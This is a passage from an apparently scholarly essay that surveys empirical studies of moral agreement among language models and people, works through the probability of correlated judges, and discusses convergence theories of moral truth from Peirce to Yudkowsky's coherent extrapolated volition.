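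No study in this section starts learners with different credences in moral theories, then shows them the same moral evidence and measures how their credences change. Fehlauer and colleagues varied the starting point but measured next-word predictions. Del Pinal and colleagues measured attitudes to moral theories but varied the teacher. Christian and colleagues gave different models the same evidence but measured the scores they gave to words.

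Researchers could combine parts of these experiments by training two copies of a model on different constitutions, one to lean towards utilitarianism and the other towards a duty-based theory. They would then train both copies on the same moral judgements and regularly estimate each copy's credences with a method like Smolin and Wilder's, which infers a single degree of belief from many kinds of output. If the copies updated roughly by Bayes' rule and used the same likelihoods, judgements about cases where the theories conflict should bring their credences together, while judgements about cases where the theories agree should leave each copy's odds between them almost unchanged.

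The experiment would also need a control group given the same amount of further training on text unrelated to morality. Any further training can weaken the effects of earlier training, so two copies might grow more alike because both were losing what they had learned from their constitutions.

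## How far AI systems from different developers agree on moral questions

Models from rival companies differ in both their starting points and their teachers, so comparing them can't show which of the two matters, whereas a controlled training experiment could. The comparison does show how much the moral judgements people receive depend on which company's model they ask.

### Verdicts and reasons on the same 500 cases

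In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared the verdicts and reasons that people and language models gave on moral questions. They chose 500 short items, 100 each on commonsense morality, duties, justice, utilitarianism and virtue, from a public collection called ETHICS. Three people from a pool of five judged each item, as did three leading commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) and four smaller models whose weights anyone can download.

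Two people gave the same verdict 88.1 per cent of the time, and two frontier models 91.2 per cent of the time. Each item has two possible answers, so judges answering at random would also agree on about half. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, people scored 0.755 and the frontier models 0.815, so the models agreed with one another only slightly more than the people did.

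The frontier models also tended to depart from the majority human verdict on the same items. Each departed from it about 11 per cent of the time. Two models agreed on 91 per cent of items, compared with about 80 per cent if their departures had been independent. These figures imply that when one model departed from the majority, a second model did too about 60 per cent of the time. Some of these items probably divided the people too.

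When people and models judged an act wrong, they selected one or more reasons from a list of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges, whether people or models, by dividing the number of principles that both chose by the number that at least one chose. If one judge picks harm and respect and the other picks harm and truthfulness, the overlap is 1/3. For some items, judges also chose a single main reason, and the researchers measured how often two judges chose the same one.

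| | Among people | Among frontier models | Among open models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense cases | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.566 | 0.350 |
| Principles, duty cases | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.297 | 0.235 |
| Main reason, duty cases | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| Main reason, justice cases | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.648 |

The frontier models shared principles with one another far more than people did. In commonsense cases, the overlap between a model's principles and a person's was only slightly smaller than the overlap between two people's.

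Some differences between people and models were systematic. In one duty case, a driver says he does not need to pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty, while every model called it morally wrong. Across the duty cases, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9 per cent), and frontier models most often chose "morally wrong" (57 per cent). People cited promise-keeping more than any other principle in these cases, and models cited it much less. A learner taught by models would therefore be given different reasons from one taught by people, even where the verdicts matched.

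The human figures come from very few people, all with a broadly Central European background. In a pool of five, each annotator belongs to four of the ten pairs, so replacing one could change the results noticeably. A more varied pool would probably agree less, which would make the models look more alike by comparison. ETHICS has been public since 2020, so it may also have been in the models' training data. The principles a model selects may not be the ones that produced its verdict.

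Models may also be able to identify reasons that they leave out of their ordinary answers. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to list what a good analysis of a dilemma should consider, then compared the lists with ones written by philosophers. On 100 dilemmas, lists from three frontier models covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' considerations, while the models' ordinary answers covered 68 to 72 per cent. This suggests that people and models differ more in which reasons they emphasise than in which they can identify. However, the small model Mistral 7B scored 86 per cent, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the test may mostly reward long lists.

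### Disputed cases and famous dilemmas

At least four of the five models in Madur's experiment appear to have agreed on about 94 of 100 scenarios. All five gave the same verdict on 79. High average agreement could still hide disagreement about hard cases, and on the other 21 scenarios a measure similar to kappa fell to 0.08, close to chance. But Madur picked out those 21 because at least one model had dissented, so low agreement was guaranteed. On average, 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed on each of these scenarios. Six pairs agree when one model dissents and four when two do, so the average implies a lone dissenter in about 15 of the 21, which together with the 79 makes about 94.

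Agreement was lower when models had to say who was at fault, with "everyone" and "no one" among the options. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Qwen 2.5's kappa with each of the other models ranged from 0.32 to 0.44. Altering the scenarios slightly increased agreement between models, especially where a model changed its verdict, because outliers often moved towards the majority. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from unstable verdicts rather than lasting differences in moral outlook.

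*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* compared models from eight developers on well-known dilemmas. All eight said that a man may steal a drug to save his wife's life if he can't afford it. Seven would divert the trolley with a switch, and six refused to push the man off the footbridge. Gemini 2.5 Pro would push him, and Mistral Medium 3.1 declined to choose in either case. The models were more united against pushing than the philosophers in Bourget and Chalmers's survey.

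The models disagreed more about whom to leave behind when a lifeboat can hold only eight of its nine occupants. Four chose an artist, three an elderly grandmother and one a sailor. According to the study, famous dilemmas may prompt well-rehearsed summaries instead of fresh judgements. Near-unanimity on the trolley cases is therefore weak evidence that models would agree about an unfamiliar problem.

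### Differences between developers

Models can agree that an act is wrong but disagree about how wrong it is. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) studied this using the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgements draw on separate concerns for care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Kirgis asked 21 models from six developers to rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). One described an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Kirgis compared the models' ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans.

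On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. Models from the same developer tended to have similar patterns of ratings, and OpenAI's models rated disloyalty especially leniently. Questions with only two possible answers would miss many of these differences, because a model that rates the employee's joke 1 and one that rates it 3 may both answer "wrong".

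Differences also appear when models explain themselves in their own words. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had GPT, Claude and Gemini models debate who was to blame in various situations. GPT cited consent and personal boundaries roughly 17 per cent more often than Gemini, which favoured empathetic communication. The models' values were more alike when they agreed on the verdict. Machidon and colleagues' list of ten broad principles may have obscured such differences.

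### Differences between languages

A model's moral judgements can vary with the language of the question as well as with the model's developer. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One data set contained dilemmas that people had judged in their own languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' agreement with those judgements was 0.75 in English, between 0.47 and 0.63 in Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish, and 0.32 in Hindi.

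Farid and colleagues conclude that verdicts differ across languages more than reasoning does. They used a second model to classify the explanations given by Qwen 3.5 27B, their best performer. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where duty-based reasoning was most common.

The two results are hard to compare, though, because the verdicts come from 13 models and the classified explanations come from one. The second result mostly shows that this one model reasons in similar terms in different languages. "Utilitarian" is also a broad label, and two explanations that fit it can reach opposite conclusions about which outcome is better.

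### Whether models are more alike than people

Models also give similar answers to questions outside morality. Jiang and colleagues (2025) argued that models form an "Artificial Hivemind", converging on similar answers even to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the evidence. Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, an easy test to pass because answers to the same request at least share a topic.

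Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs counted as highly similar by the original standard. Ordinary pairs met that standard two to three times as often, so some homogeneity remains. But the original study collected no answers from people, so it could not show that models' answers are more uniform than people's.

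In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models from six developers and about 250 people for reasonable amounts in 25 legal situations. The spread of answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 of the questions, and people's answers usually varied more. Most models said a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a home for repairs, for example. There were exceptions, such as how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation, where models' answers varied far more than people's. The models' median answer to that question was 90 days, compared with 10 for people.

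*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared which sentences in a text models and readers consider most important, a choice with no correct answer and no moral content. Models agreed with one another several times more than they agreed with readers. Their agreement on moral questions may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to give the same answers.

### Why models might agree

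This agreement is weaker evidence for the shared view if the models copied a common source than if they reached the view separately. Four causes are plausible, and they lead to different predictions.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping web text | Models agree before any fine-tuning | Moral judgements from each developer's model straight after pretraining |
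| Similar instructions to the people who rate answers | Agreement rises during preference training | The instructions, and copies of a model trained by the same raters under different ones |
| Similar company policies | Agreement is highest on subjects the policies cover | The policies, and questions both inside and outside their scope |
| Training on other models' output | Models agree most with those whose text they learned from | Records of which training text came from models, and models trained only on older text |

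Overlapping web text is a plausible cause of agreement. Patel and colleagues note that many developers draw on the same large collections of web pages, such as those derived from the Common Crawl archive. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) offers some evidence about how such text might shape moral concepts. The study used three models that had only been pretrained, and trained a small classifier for each of Haidt's six concerns to recognise it in a model's internal activity. Each classifier yields a direction in that activity. The similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

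The six moral directions had an average similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. The models therefore represented the moral concerns as distinct but with something in common. Haidt's theory puts care, fairness and liberty in one group, because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another, because they bind communities together. The study found no sign of these groups in the models. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, perhaps because people write about protecting both the vulnerable and the sacred.

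The models' overall arrangement of moral concepts formed within the first 5,000 training steps and was similar across model sizes and designs. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that it reflects the statistics of the training text rather than the categories of moral psychology. If so, developers who use similar text would tend to produce models that organise moral concepts in similar ways. But all three models came from one developer and learned from comparable text, so the study couldn't test whether different text would produce a different arrangement. Its test for Haidt's two groups also could not have produced a statistically significant result, because there are only ten ways to split six concerns into two groups of three.

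Farid and colleagues' results complicate the idea that AI systems agree on moral questions because they were trained on the same text. They searched the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, for phrases that matched its moral reasoning. Only about 3 per cent of its English output repeated the matching text word for word. One large web collection supplied more than 90 per cent of the matches for English answers but only 18 per cent for Russian ones. They conclude that similar moral reasoning doesn't require the same source text. However, matching phrases don't show which documents influenced an answer, and the model may apply in Russian what it learned in English.

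Models with a common origin do not necessarily agree closely. The four open models that Machidon and colleagues tested all belong to Google's Gemma family or build on it, yet they agreed less about reasons than the frontier models from three separate companies. The later stages of training may explain this, or the smaller models may be less consistent.

Later training can also make models differ. Kirgis found that models from the same developer were similar, possibly because each company fine-tunes its models differently, though he says he can't establish the cause. Differences in pretraining could also contribute, as Christian and colleagues found with reward models built from Llama and Gemma. Outsiders can't tell these influences apart in commercial models because companies don't publish enough about their data, instructions to raters or internal policies.

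### Whether newer models agree more

Kirgis provides the most direct evidence on how models' moral judgements change as they become more capable. For almost every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the American average than earlier ones, and they moved in the same direction, towards care, fairness and liberty and away from loyalty and authority. Kirgis reports that differences between models also increased with capability, which can happen when some models move further than others. For example, if people rate a betrayal 2.5 on average, two companies' older models might rate it 2.4 and 2.2. If their newer models rate it 1.9 and 1.3, both have moved away from people in the same direction, but the gap between them has grown from 0.2 to 0.6.

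It is also uncertain whether models are moving away from human moral views. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models matched human moral and political values more closely. The findings may differ because the studies used different models, questions or groups of people.

The evidence on verdicts weakly suggests more agreement. In Machidon and colleagues' study, the frontier models were more alike than the smaller open ones. The larger of the two Gemma models matched the majority human verdict on 85.9 per cent of items and the smaller on 78.5 per cent, but the two GaMS models, Slovene versions of Gemma, barely differed. In Madur's experiment, switching on reasoning raised the average number of agreeing pairs on the 21 disputed scenarios from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. That result is tentative because it was not statistically significant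 after correction for the number of tests. These comparisons also involve differences in size or reasoning, which are not the same as differences in release date.

Newer models may therefore agree more about which acts are wrong while differing more about how wrong they are. Researchers could test this by giving the same questions to older and newer models from each developer and to people from several countries, and collecting ratings and reasons as well as verdicts. Newer models might agree on published questions because they had learned the answers, so the questions would have to be unpublished.

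## When agreement among learners is evidence of moral truth

Suppose researchers ran this comparison with unpublished questions and found that the newest models from every developer gave almost identical answers. Models track moral truth if what is right and wrong influences their verdicts, so that they tend to be correct. The agreement would be evidence that the models track moral truth only if it were more probable when they do than when they don't.

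### Separate sources and shared text

Suppose five learners judge whether an act is wrong, and all give the same verdict. If they track the truth, each is right with probability 0.8. If they don't, each verdict is like a coin toss. If every learner has its own source, so that their errors are independent, the probabilities of unanimity are

0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ = 0.328 if they track the truth, and 0.5⁵ + 0.5⁵ = 0.0625 if they don't

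The likelihood ratio is about 5.2, so someone who started with a credence of 0.5 that the learners track the truth should move to 0.84.

Suppose all five learners trained on the same body of text, and there is some chance that they all repeat the verdict it contains. If they do, they will agree whether or not the text is reliable.

| Chance that all five repeat the text | Unanimity if they track the truth | Unanimity if they don't | Likelihood ratio |
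|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.328 | 0.063 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.664 | 0.531 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.933 | 0.906 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the learners' agreement is no evidence about whether they or their text track the truth. Their verdict could still be evidence for a person who already trusts the text. If the text is right 80 per cent of the time, its verdict multiplies the odds that the verdict is true by 4, but only once, however many learners repeat it. Five independent learners with the same reliability who agreed would multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024.

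Separate sources are not enough if the learners share a bias. Suppose the rival explanation is that everyone inherits a disposition to condemn this kind of act, and so condemns it with probability 0.9 whether or not it is wrong. Unanimity then has a probability of 0.59 under the rival and 0.328 under tracking, so it favours the rival over tracking, even though it favours tracking over coin-tossing.

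### Condorcet's theorem and shared errors

The usual reason for trusting agreement is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each member of a jury is more likely than not to be right, and they vote independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the jury grows and approaches certainty. With jurors who are each right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of nine is right 73 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. But if each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority becomes less reliable as the jury grows. With jurors who are each right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time. Killoren could not show that moral intuition is right more often than chance, so we cannot assume that agreement among more people makes a moral judgement more likely to be true.

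Shared errors limit how accurate a jury can become as it grows. Suppose jurors are right 70 per cent of the time on four fifths of questions, but a shared prejudice reduces this to 20 per cent on the rest. Each juror is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost always right on the first group of questions and almost always wrong on the second, so its accuracy approaches 80 per cent. If the prejudice affected most questions, a large jury could be less accurate than a single juror.

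A formula from survey statistics estimates how much independent information a group of judges provides. If there are *k* judges and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, then

effective number of independent judges = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from the variance of the judges' average error. Correlation among the errors of *k* judges makes this variance 1 + (*k* − 1)*r* times what it would be if the errors were independent. The effective number is the number of independent judges whose average error would have the same variance. It equals *k* when *r* is 0 and 1 when *r* is 1. For any positive *r*, it cannot exceed 1 ÷ *r*, no matter how many judges join.

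Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models classified 1,000 pairs of statements by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the effective number was 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18. Adding models with similarly correlated errors could not raise it above about 2.6.

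The majority of the nine models was right 72 per cent of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1 per cent of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem, since Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. People's errors are correlated too, but less strongly. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on three sets of such questions, while the nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5.

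Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a less extreme result for ten judges, made up of five small open models with two styles of prompt each, that chose the better of two responses. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206, which made the ten equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. In a separate test, two models that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second seed raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11, so although the two models were not exact copies, the second added much less evidence than an independent judge would.

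More capable models may be even less independent. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, so together the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found, among more than 350 models, that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time.

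The effective number can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues warn that it measures variation in the average error and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In one test, they changed which answers counted as correct so that a group of judges with the same weakness would fail together. The majority became less reliable, but the correlation between all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which raised the implied effective number from 3.4 to 6.0.

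All these studies need accepted answers to identify the errors they correlate. Moral questions have no such answer key, which also makes moral intuitions hard to calibrate. The models that refuse to push the man off the footbridge share an error if pushing him is right, but are all correct if it is wrong. Researchers could instead score models against the majority human verdict. Machidon and colleagues' models tended to depart from that verdict on the same items, but these are shared departures from human opinion, not necessarily from moral truth. The correlations from other tasks are a reason to suspect that moral agreement among nine models is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges, but we can't infer from them how much weaker.

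### Agreement between moral theories

People also appeal to agreement between theories. If utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists would all tell someone not to betray a friend, that advice may seem especially secure. Kappel, Andersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Epistemic Significance of Convergence in Ethical Theory* that explaining why such agreement should increase our confidence is harder than most people would think, even if we reject moral scepticism.

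One difficulty is that agreement among moral theories does not support a verdict in the way that agreement among independent witnesses does. Suppose a learner divides a credence of 0.95 among five rival theories and keeps 0.05 for the possibility that all of them are false. If all five forbid an act, the learner's credence that it is wrong should be at least 0.95, but only because the five theories cover most of the possibilities the learner takes seriously. Their agreement cannot raise the learner's credence that one of them is true, whereas independent witnesses could make a verdict almost certain by agreeing.

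Another difficulty is how the theories came to agree. Baumann suggests in *Looking Back and Ahead* that rival traditions moved closer as philosophers revised them in response to objections. Utilitarians responded to counterexamples by adding goods to their account of what makes an outcome valuable. On the other side, W. D. Ross gave up absolute duties because he could not accept that people must keep a promise however terrible the results. Many philosophers also used reflective equilibrium, which gives weight to the judgements they already held.

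Baumann describes this history as little more than a guess, and he uses it to explain why theories with different foundations could give the same verdicts without any great coincidence. If the history is right, the theories' agreement is also weaker evidence. Philosophers who adjust a theory until it condemns betrayal would do so whether or not their intuition about betrayal was correct, so the likelihood ratio for the resulting agreement is close to 1, as it is for learners that repeat a shared text. Agreement on a case that played no part in shaping the theories would be more informative.

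### Whether moral opinion has converged on the truth

Michael Smith, whose analysis of moral reasons also relies on convergence, says that argument helped to resolve some past disputes, including those over slavery, workers' rights, women's rights and democracy, and he uses this to argue for moral realism. He infers that fully rational people would come to agree about present disputes too. He thinks the best explanation of this tendency to agree is that people are converging on moral truths that are far from obvious.

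Hassan discusses a similar argument by Michael Huemer, who claims that many societies have moved in a liberal direction on war, torture, slavery, democracy and women's suffrage. Huemer thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if each change had a separate cause unrelated to moral truth.

Hassan grants for the sake of argument that opinions have converged, but replies that this may have happened for reasons unrelated to truth. An argument may change someone's mind because the speaker is eloquent or good-looking. People may also be afraid to disagree with the majority. He cites a 1936 experiment by Muzafer Sherif in which people watched a spot of light that seemed to move in a dark room. They saw quite different movements at first, but their reports converged when they had to describe what they saw to the group.

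Other causes of agreement don't involve argument. More people now wear the same brands of shoes, but nobody takes this as evidence of a truth about shoes. A community may care more about having shared rules than about which rules it has, just as a football team needs matching kit, whatever the colour. Rulers can also reward people for adopting their morality or penalise them for rejecting it. Hassan's examples include a tax on non-Muslims in Islamic states and the advantages that Scandinavian nobles gained by converting to Christianity.

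These causes might explain separate changes better than they explain a broad trend across many issues. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, offers a single account of the trend. Most people dislike being abused for the benefit of those in power, so they demand better treatment whenever they are strong enough to get it. Prosperous societies also suppress violence more effectively, which makes it easier for people to empathise with each other. Since these forces operate in every society, moral opinion could become more liberal around the world even if there were no moral facts. Cofnas concludes that realism and its denial largely predict the same outcome, so the convergence alone supports neither.

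Moral opinions may not have converged in the first place. Opinions everywhere can move in the same direction and remain just as far apart. *Testing Moral Progress* argues that moral opinions have changed without clearly becoming less varied than they were thousands of years ago, and that rising wealth explains the changes better than moral learning does.

Huemer objects that anti-realists cannot treat disagreement as evidence against realism and then refuse to count agreement in its favour. Hassan denies this symmetry. The rules of probability partly support Huemer. If a failure to converge counts against the claim that people track moral truth, convergence must count for it, but it may count for very little. Suppose opinions would converge with probability 0.95 if people track moral truth and 0.90 if they don't. Convergence then multiplies the odds that people track moral truth by about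 1.06 (0.95 ÷ 0.90), while a failure to converge halves them (0.05 ÷ 0.10).

Hassan also claims too much when he says that the mere possibility of other explanations defeats the argument. A far-fetched rival would leave most of the evidence for tracking intact. How much a rival weakens that evidence depends on how probable convergence would be if the rival were true, which in turn depends on the historical details. He and Smith's other critics are right that realists have not yet shown from the historical record that facts and good reasoning changed people's minds more than force or social pressure did. His argument also covers only the opinions of the general public, so it leaves open whether agreement among moral philosophers would be better evidence.

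### What the disagreement simulations show about agreement

Gustafsson and Peterson's simulations are the reverse of Smith's argument, since they treat lasting disagreement as a sign that moral facts do not influence us. Vallinder and Olsson (2013), in *Do computer simulations support the Argument from Disagreement?*, explain the rule behind these simulations:

new opinion = *a* × the truth + (1 − *a*) × the average of nearby opinions

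Here *a* is the strength of the truth's influence, and opinions run from 0 (the act deserves complete condemnation) to 1 (it deserves the highest praise). Suppose the truth is 0.25, *a* is 0.1, and a cluster of learners all hold the opinion 0.85. Their next opinion is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.79. Their distance from the truth shrinks by a tenth in every round, so separate clusters eventually converge on it.

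If *a* is 0, learners that ignore opinions far from their own stay in separate camps, but learners that listen to a wide enough range of opinions still reach consensus, and the opinion they settle on is true only by luck. In this model, consensus is therefore good evidence of truth among learners that ignore distant opinions, but almost no evidence among learners that listen to everyone.

Vallinder and Olsson ran similar simulations in a program called Laputa. Each learner has a credence in a yes-or-no moral claim and uses Bayes' rule to update it on private evidence and other learners' arguments. It also updates its trust in each source. When private evidence was right 75 per cent of the time, the average society ended with a majority that believed the truth and a substantial minority that didn't. When private evidence was no better than chance, the average society split evenly. A 70 to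 30 split could therefore be evidence for, rather than against, the view that moral facts influence people.

An even split is not decisive in Laputa either, because reliable learners can also end up evenly divided if they begin by treating one another as liars. Suppose two learners both lean towards a claim. Each hears the other argue for it and, out of distrust, becomes less confident. Once one of them has changed sides, each takes the other's arguments as further support for its own view, and they become certain of opposite conclusions.

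These results weaken Gustafsson and Peterson's argument, as does De Langhe's finding about learners with different standards of evidence, but they help the realist less than they may seem to. Vallinder and Olsson suggest that most deep moral conflicts are closer to 70–30 than to 50–50, but they support this mainly by noting that most nations have rejected capital punishment, which is not a count of individual opinions. The even split is also an average over 100,000 simulated societies. A single society with no access to moral truth may still end up lopsided or unanimous, and we have only one human history to compare with the averages.

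### What would make agreement more telling

Agreement would be better evidence if the learners had more varied sources. Learners trained on texts from societies with little contact could not all be copying one author. But sources with different names may not be independent. Models from rival companies, for example, make correlated errors. Even independent texts would come from human beings, who may share biases that helped their ancestors survive, and from societies with similar problems to solve. Variety can therefore make copying an unlikely explanation for agreement without ruling out Cofnas's explanation. A more varied group is also not always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.88 to 3.83, but the majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of just three of the leading models.

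Predicting how opinions will change would guard against inventing an explanation afterwards. Someone who thinks that learners track moral truth could predict their verdict on an open question, such as whether it is wrong to farm insects. A correct prediction would be good evidence for this view only if the rival explanations predicted something else. Anyone can extend a trend towards wider moral concern without knowing why it exists, and Hassan notes that theories about the social function of morality make predictions too. Concern for animals has grown even though they cannot protest or vote. This counts against self-interest as the whole explanation, but the growth could be due to empathy rather than to tracking moral truth.

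Convergence on conclusions that the teachers rejected would be harder to explain by copying. Suppose three learners, trained on separate collections of eighteenth-century writing that defends slavery, all conclude that slavery is wrong. If a learner that only copies would reach this conclusion by accident with probability 0.05, all three would do so with probability 0.000125. If a learner that tracks the truth would reach it with probability 0.3, all three would do so with probability 0.027, which is 216 times as high.

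That ratio could shrink quickly if we consider other explanations. The collections might include a few abolitionists, or the learners might have applied their teachers' principles more consistently than the teachers did. Consistency would show that the teachers had contradicted themselves, but not which of their beliefs was false. Learners can also depart from their teachers in the same way because of how they work, much as all six of Keshmirian and colleagues' models shifted in the same direction when they discussed personal dilemmas in groups. A shared preference for simple, universal rules might lead all three learners to condemn slavery with probability 0.3 whether or not it was wrong, and the likelihood ratio against that explanation would be 1. Repeating the experiment with learners of very different designs would make a shared preference less likely, but any learner that goes beyond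 its teachers needs some way of generalising from what they taught it.

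## Accounts on which moral truth is what inquirers would converge on

Some philosophers hold that an act is wrong because suitable inquirers would agree that it is, much as a spelling is correct because competent writers use it. Anyone who treats agreement as evidence of moral truth assumes that the two are separate, which these philosophers deny.

Hassan quotes Bernard Williams, who thought that people might well converge in ethics, but that how things actually are would not explain the convergence, whereas in science it can. This would make agreement worthless if it were only a sign of truth, but not if truth consists in agreement, because then there is no separate fact to guide it.

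On all of these accounts, the agreement that matters is what inquirers would reach under better conditions. A town that unanimously accepts slavery is still mistaken if its people would change their minds under those conditions. Agreement among actual learners is therefore only evidence about what learners would think or want under them.

### Who has to converge, and under what conditions

In 1878 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates will ultimately agree on. He had science in mind, but later philosophers applied the idea to ethics. His inquirers can be any beings we could communicate with, and they only have to investigate for long enough. On this account, if they would never settle whether it is wrong to lie to a dying friend, neither answer is true. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that normal inquiry could create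 the truth that inquirers are looking for, because it seems too unconstrained.

In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Crispin Wright calls a claim superassertible if someone could have a justification for it that would survive any further scrutiny and any improvement in their information. This definition doesn't mention a final opinion. Inquirers need not all arrive at the claim, but nothing they could learn would permanently defeat the case for it. If every case for a moral claim and every case against it would eventually fail, neither the claim nor its denial is superassertible.

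Roderick Firth's 1952 theory replaces the community with an imagined judge. An act is wrong if every ideal observer would disapprove of it. According to a summary hosted by EPFL, an ideal observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture them all vividly, has no personal stake, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise normal. A single dissenter among such observers is enough to make a moral claim false. If some would disapprove of a white lie and others would approve, the lie is neither wrong nor right. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that people can still truly disagree about morality under this theory. The truster and the sceptic, for example, would be making conflicting predictions about the same reaction rather than each reporting their own.

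Michael Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and a coherent set of desires. A recovering alcoholic's fully rational self could safely have one drink, but would want the actual person to stay out of the bar. Smith thinks such reasons exist only if all fully rational agents would want the same things done in the same circumstances. If they wouldn't, he accepts that there are no moral facts.

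In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for a superintelligent AI, not a definition of truth. He imagines that Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Similarly, the AI would work out what all living people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where these wishes agree.

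A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent, so agreement here is not a majority vote. In the original proposal, preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, the AI should leave options open, and if humanity wants nothing coherent, the project should fail visibly and safely. Yudkowsky says the result would have "no moral authority", and that he would not have to change his own opinions to match it.

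Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, turns the idea into an account of what "right" means. For each person at a given moment, "right" refers to whatever would result from extrapolating their present way of making decisions. The entry compares this to counting apples: people can miscount, and a pill that changed their count would not change the number of apples. Likewise, a pill that made someone want to commit murder would not make murder right. On this account, each person can have a moral truth even if no two people's extrapolations converge, and convergence is needed only for people to have the same one.

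### Whether AI learners could be the inquirers

Peirce's community can include AI systems, and so can Smith's if those systems have desires. Firth's observer has to be normal in other respects, which seems to mean normal for a human being. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI calculates what people would want and does not include its own preferences.

If moral truth is what people would converge on after reflection, an AI system's credence of 0.7 that an act is wrong is a forecast that there is a 70% chance they would converge on that view. Researchers could test short-range forecasts by asking people to study a question for a month and comparing their conclusions with the system's predictions. This would give moral learners some of the calibration that moral intuitions normally lack. However, a system that accurately predicts the results of a month of reflection may not accurately predict the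 results of a thousand years of it.

AI systems would have to do more than predict people's opinions to be inquirers themselves. Two language models that had learned only how often people call lying wrong would agree with each other, but a good argument that few people had written down would not change either model's answer.

### Which minds count

The wider the group, the less likely it is to converge. Arbital considers an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It may understand every moral argument and go on making paperclips without any error in its reasoning. If a moral argument were valid only when it could persuade every mind, no moral argument would be valid. A defender of Smith could reply that such a system isn't fully rational, but Arbital regards this kind of reply as a word game unless someone can identify the defect in the system's reasoning.

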